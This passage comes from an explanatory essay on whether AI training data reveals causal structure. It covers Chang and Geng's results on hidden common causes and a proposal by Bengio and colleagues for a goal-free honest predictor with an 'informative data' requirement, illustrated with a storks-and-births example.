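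Chang and Geng also prove that if a hidden cause C affects both X and Y, a reward that depends only on X and Y can't be used to distinguish this from X causing Y. They conclude more generally that neither predicting text nor rewarding correct answers gives a model any information about interventions. The proof is sound for hidden common causes, as in the example of the shorts and the ice cream, but the general conclusion goes too far. Text that reports experiments does contain information about interventions, as the work with recorded experts showed. A model that uses tools can also set X itself, and Chang and Geng prove that its actions count as interventions if they don't depend on the usual causes of X.

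All of these scenarios are written questions with known answers. They test whether a model can reason about causes when a question calls for it. A benchmark of this kind can't show whether the model relies on hidden correlations in its ordinary predictions and actions, which was the proponents' second question.

### Informative data as a requirement

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safe AI system that would estimate the probability that a statement is true, without having goals of its own. Ideally, its estimates would match the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from combining reasonable starting beliefs with all the evidence in the data. The paper states explicitly what the training data must reveal about causes.

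One of their requirements is "informative data". Let W be the causal model of the world, Dₙ a dataset of n observations, and O everything that could in principle be observed or deduced from observations. The requirement is that

I(Dₙ; W) → I(O; W) as n grows

where I is mutual information, the measure used earlier for robot tasks and camera angles. In other words, the data must eventually reveal as much about the causal model as all possible observations would.

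For example, if the three explanations for storks and births are equally likely at the start, identifying the right one takes 1.58 bits of information. Data on storks and births alone provide zero bits, however many countries they cover. An experiment that brought storks to every country would provide 0.92 bits, since it would show whether storks cause births. A second experiment that created a baby boom would provide the rest. If such experiments are among the possible observations but never enter the dataset, the data don't meet the requirement.

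The requirement is weaker than it may look, because it compares the data only with what could be observed. If there were no chance of anyone ever doing these experiments or recording anything else relevant, zero bits would be available, and the data on storks and births would meet the requirement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that some causal models can't be told apart, such as those relating an object's mass in kilograms to its mass in pounds, where either number could be the "cause" of the other. Each number determines the other exactly, so there is no noise to reveal a direction.

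When the data leave a question open, the proposed system should report its uncertainty instead of choosing one explanation. The three stork models are still equally likely, and they predict that 80%, 50% and 50% of countries would have many births after someone brought in storks. The system would therefore estimate 60%, the average of the three. None of the models predicts 60%, but it fairly summarizes the evidence. A separate safeguard would withhold answers that seemed too likely to cause harm.

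The proposal also deals with the missing labels in the scaling argument. Before training, an automated process would mark each item as an established fact or as someone's claim, and would record each claim's source, place of publication and date. These records could help a model separate environments that ordinary pretraining mixes together and judge which explanations to trust. Bengio and colleagues specify what this process must achieve but haven't yet built it.

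Their requirement applies in the limit of endless data and doesn't determine how much data is enough. It supports their argument that the system would be accurate. Their main safety result is a separate bound on how likely training is to produce a dangerous predictor, with danger measured by the posterior's estimate of harm. They say their theorems don't settle whether a finite dataset would contain enough information for the posterior to recognize the relevant hazards.
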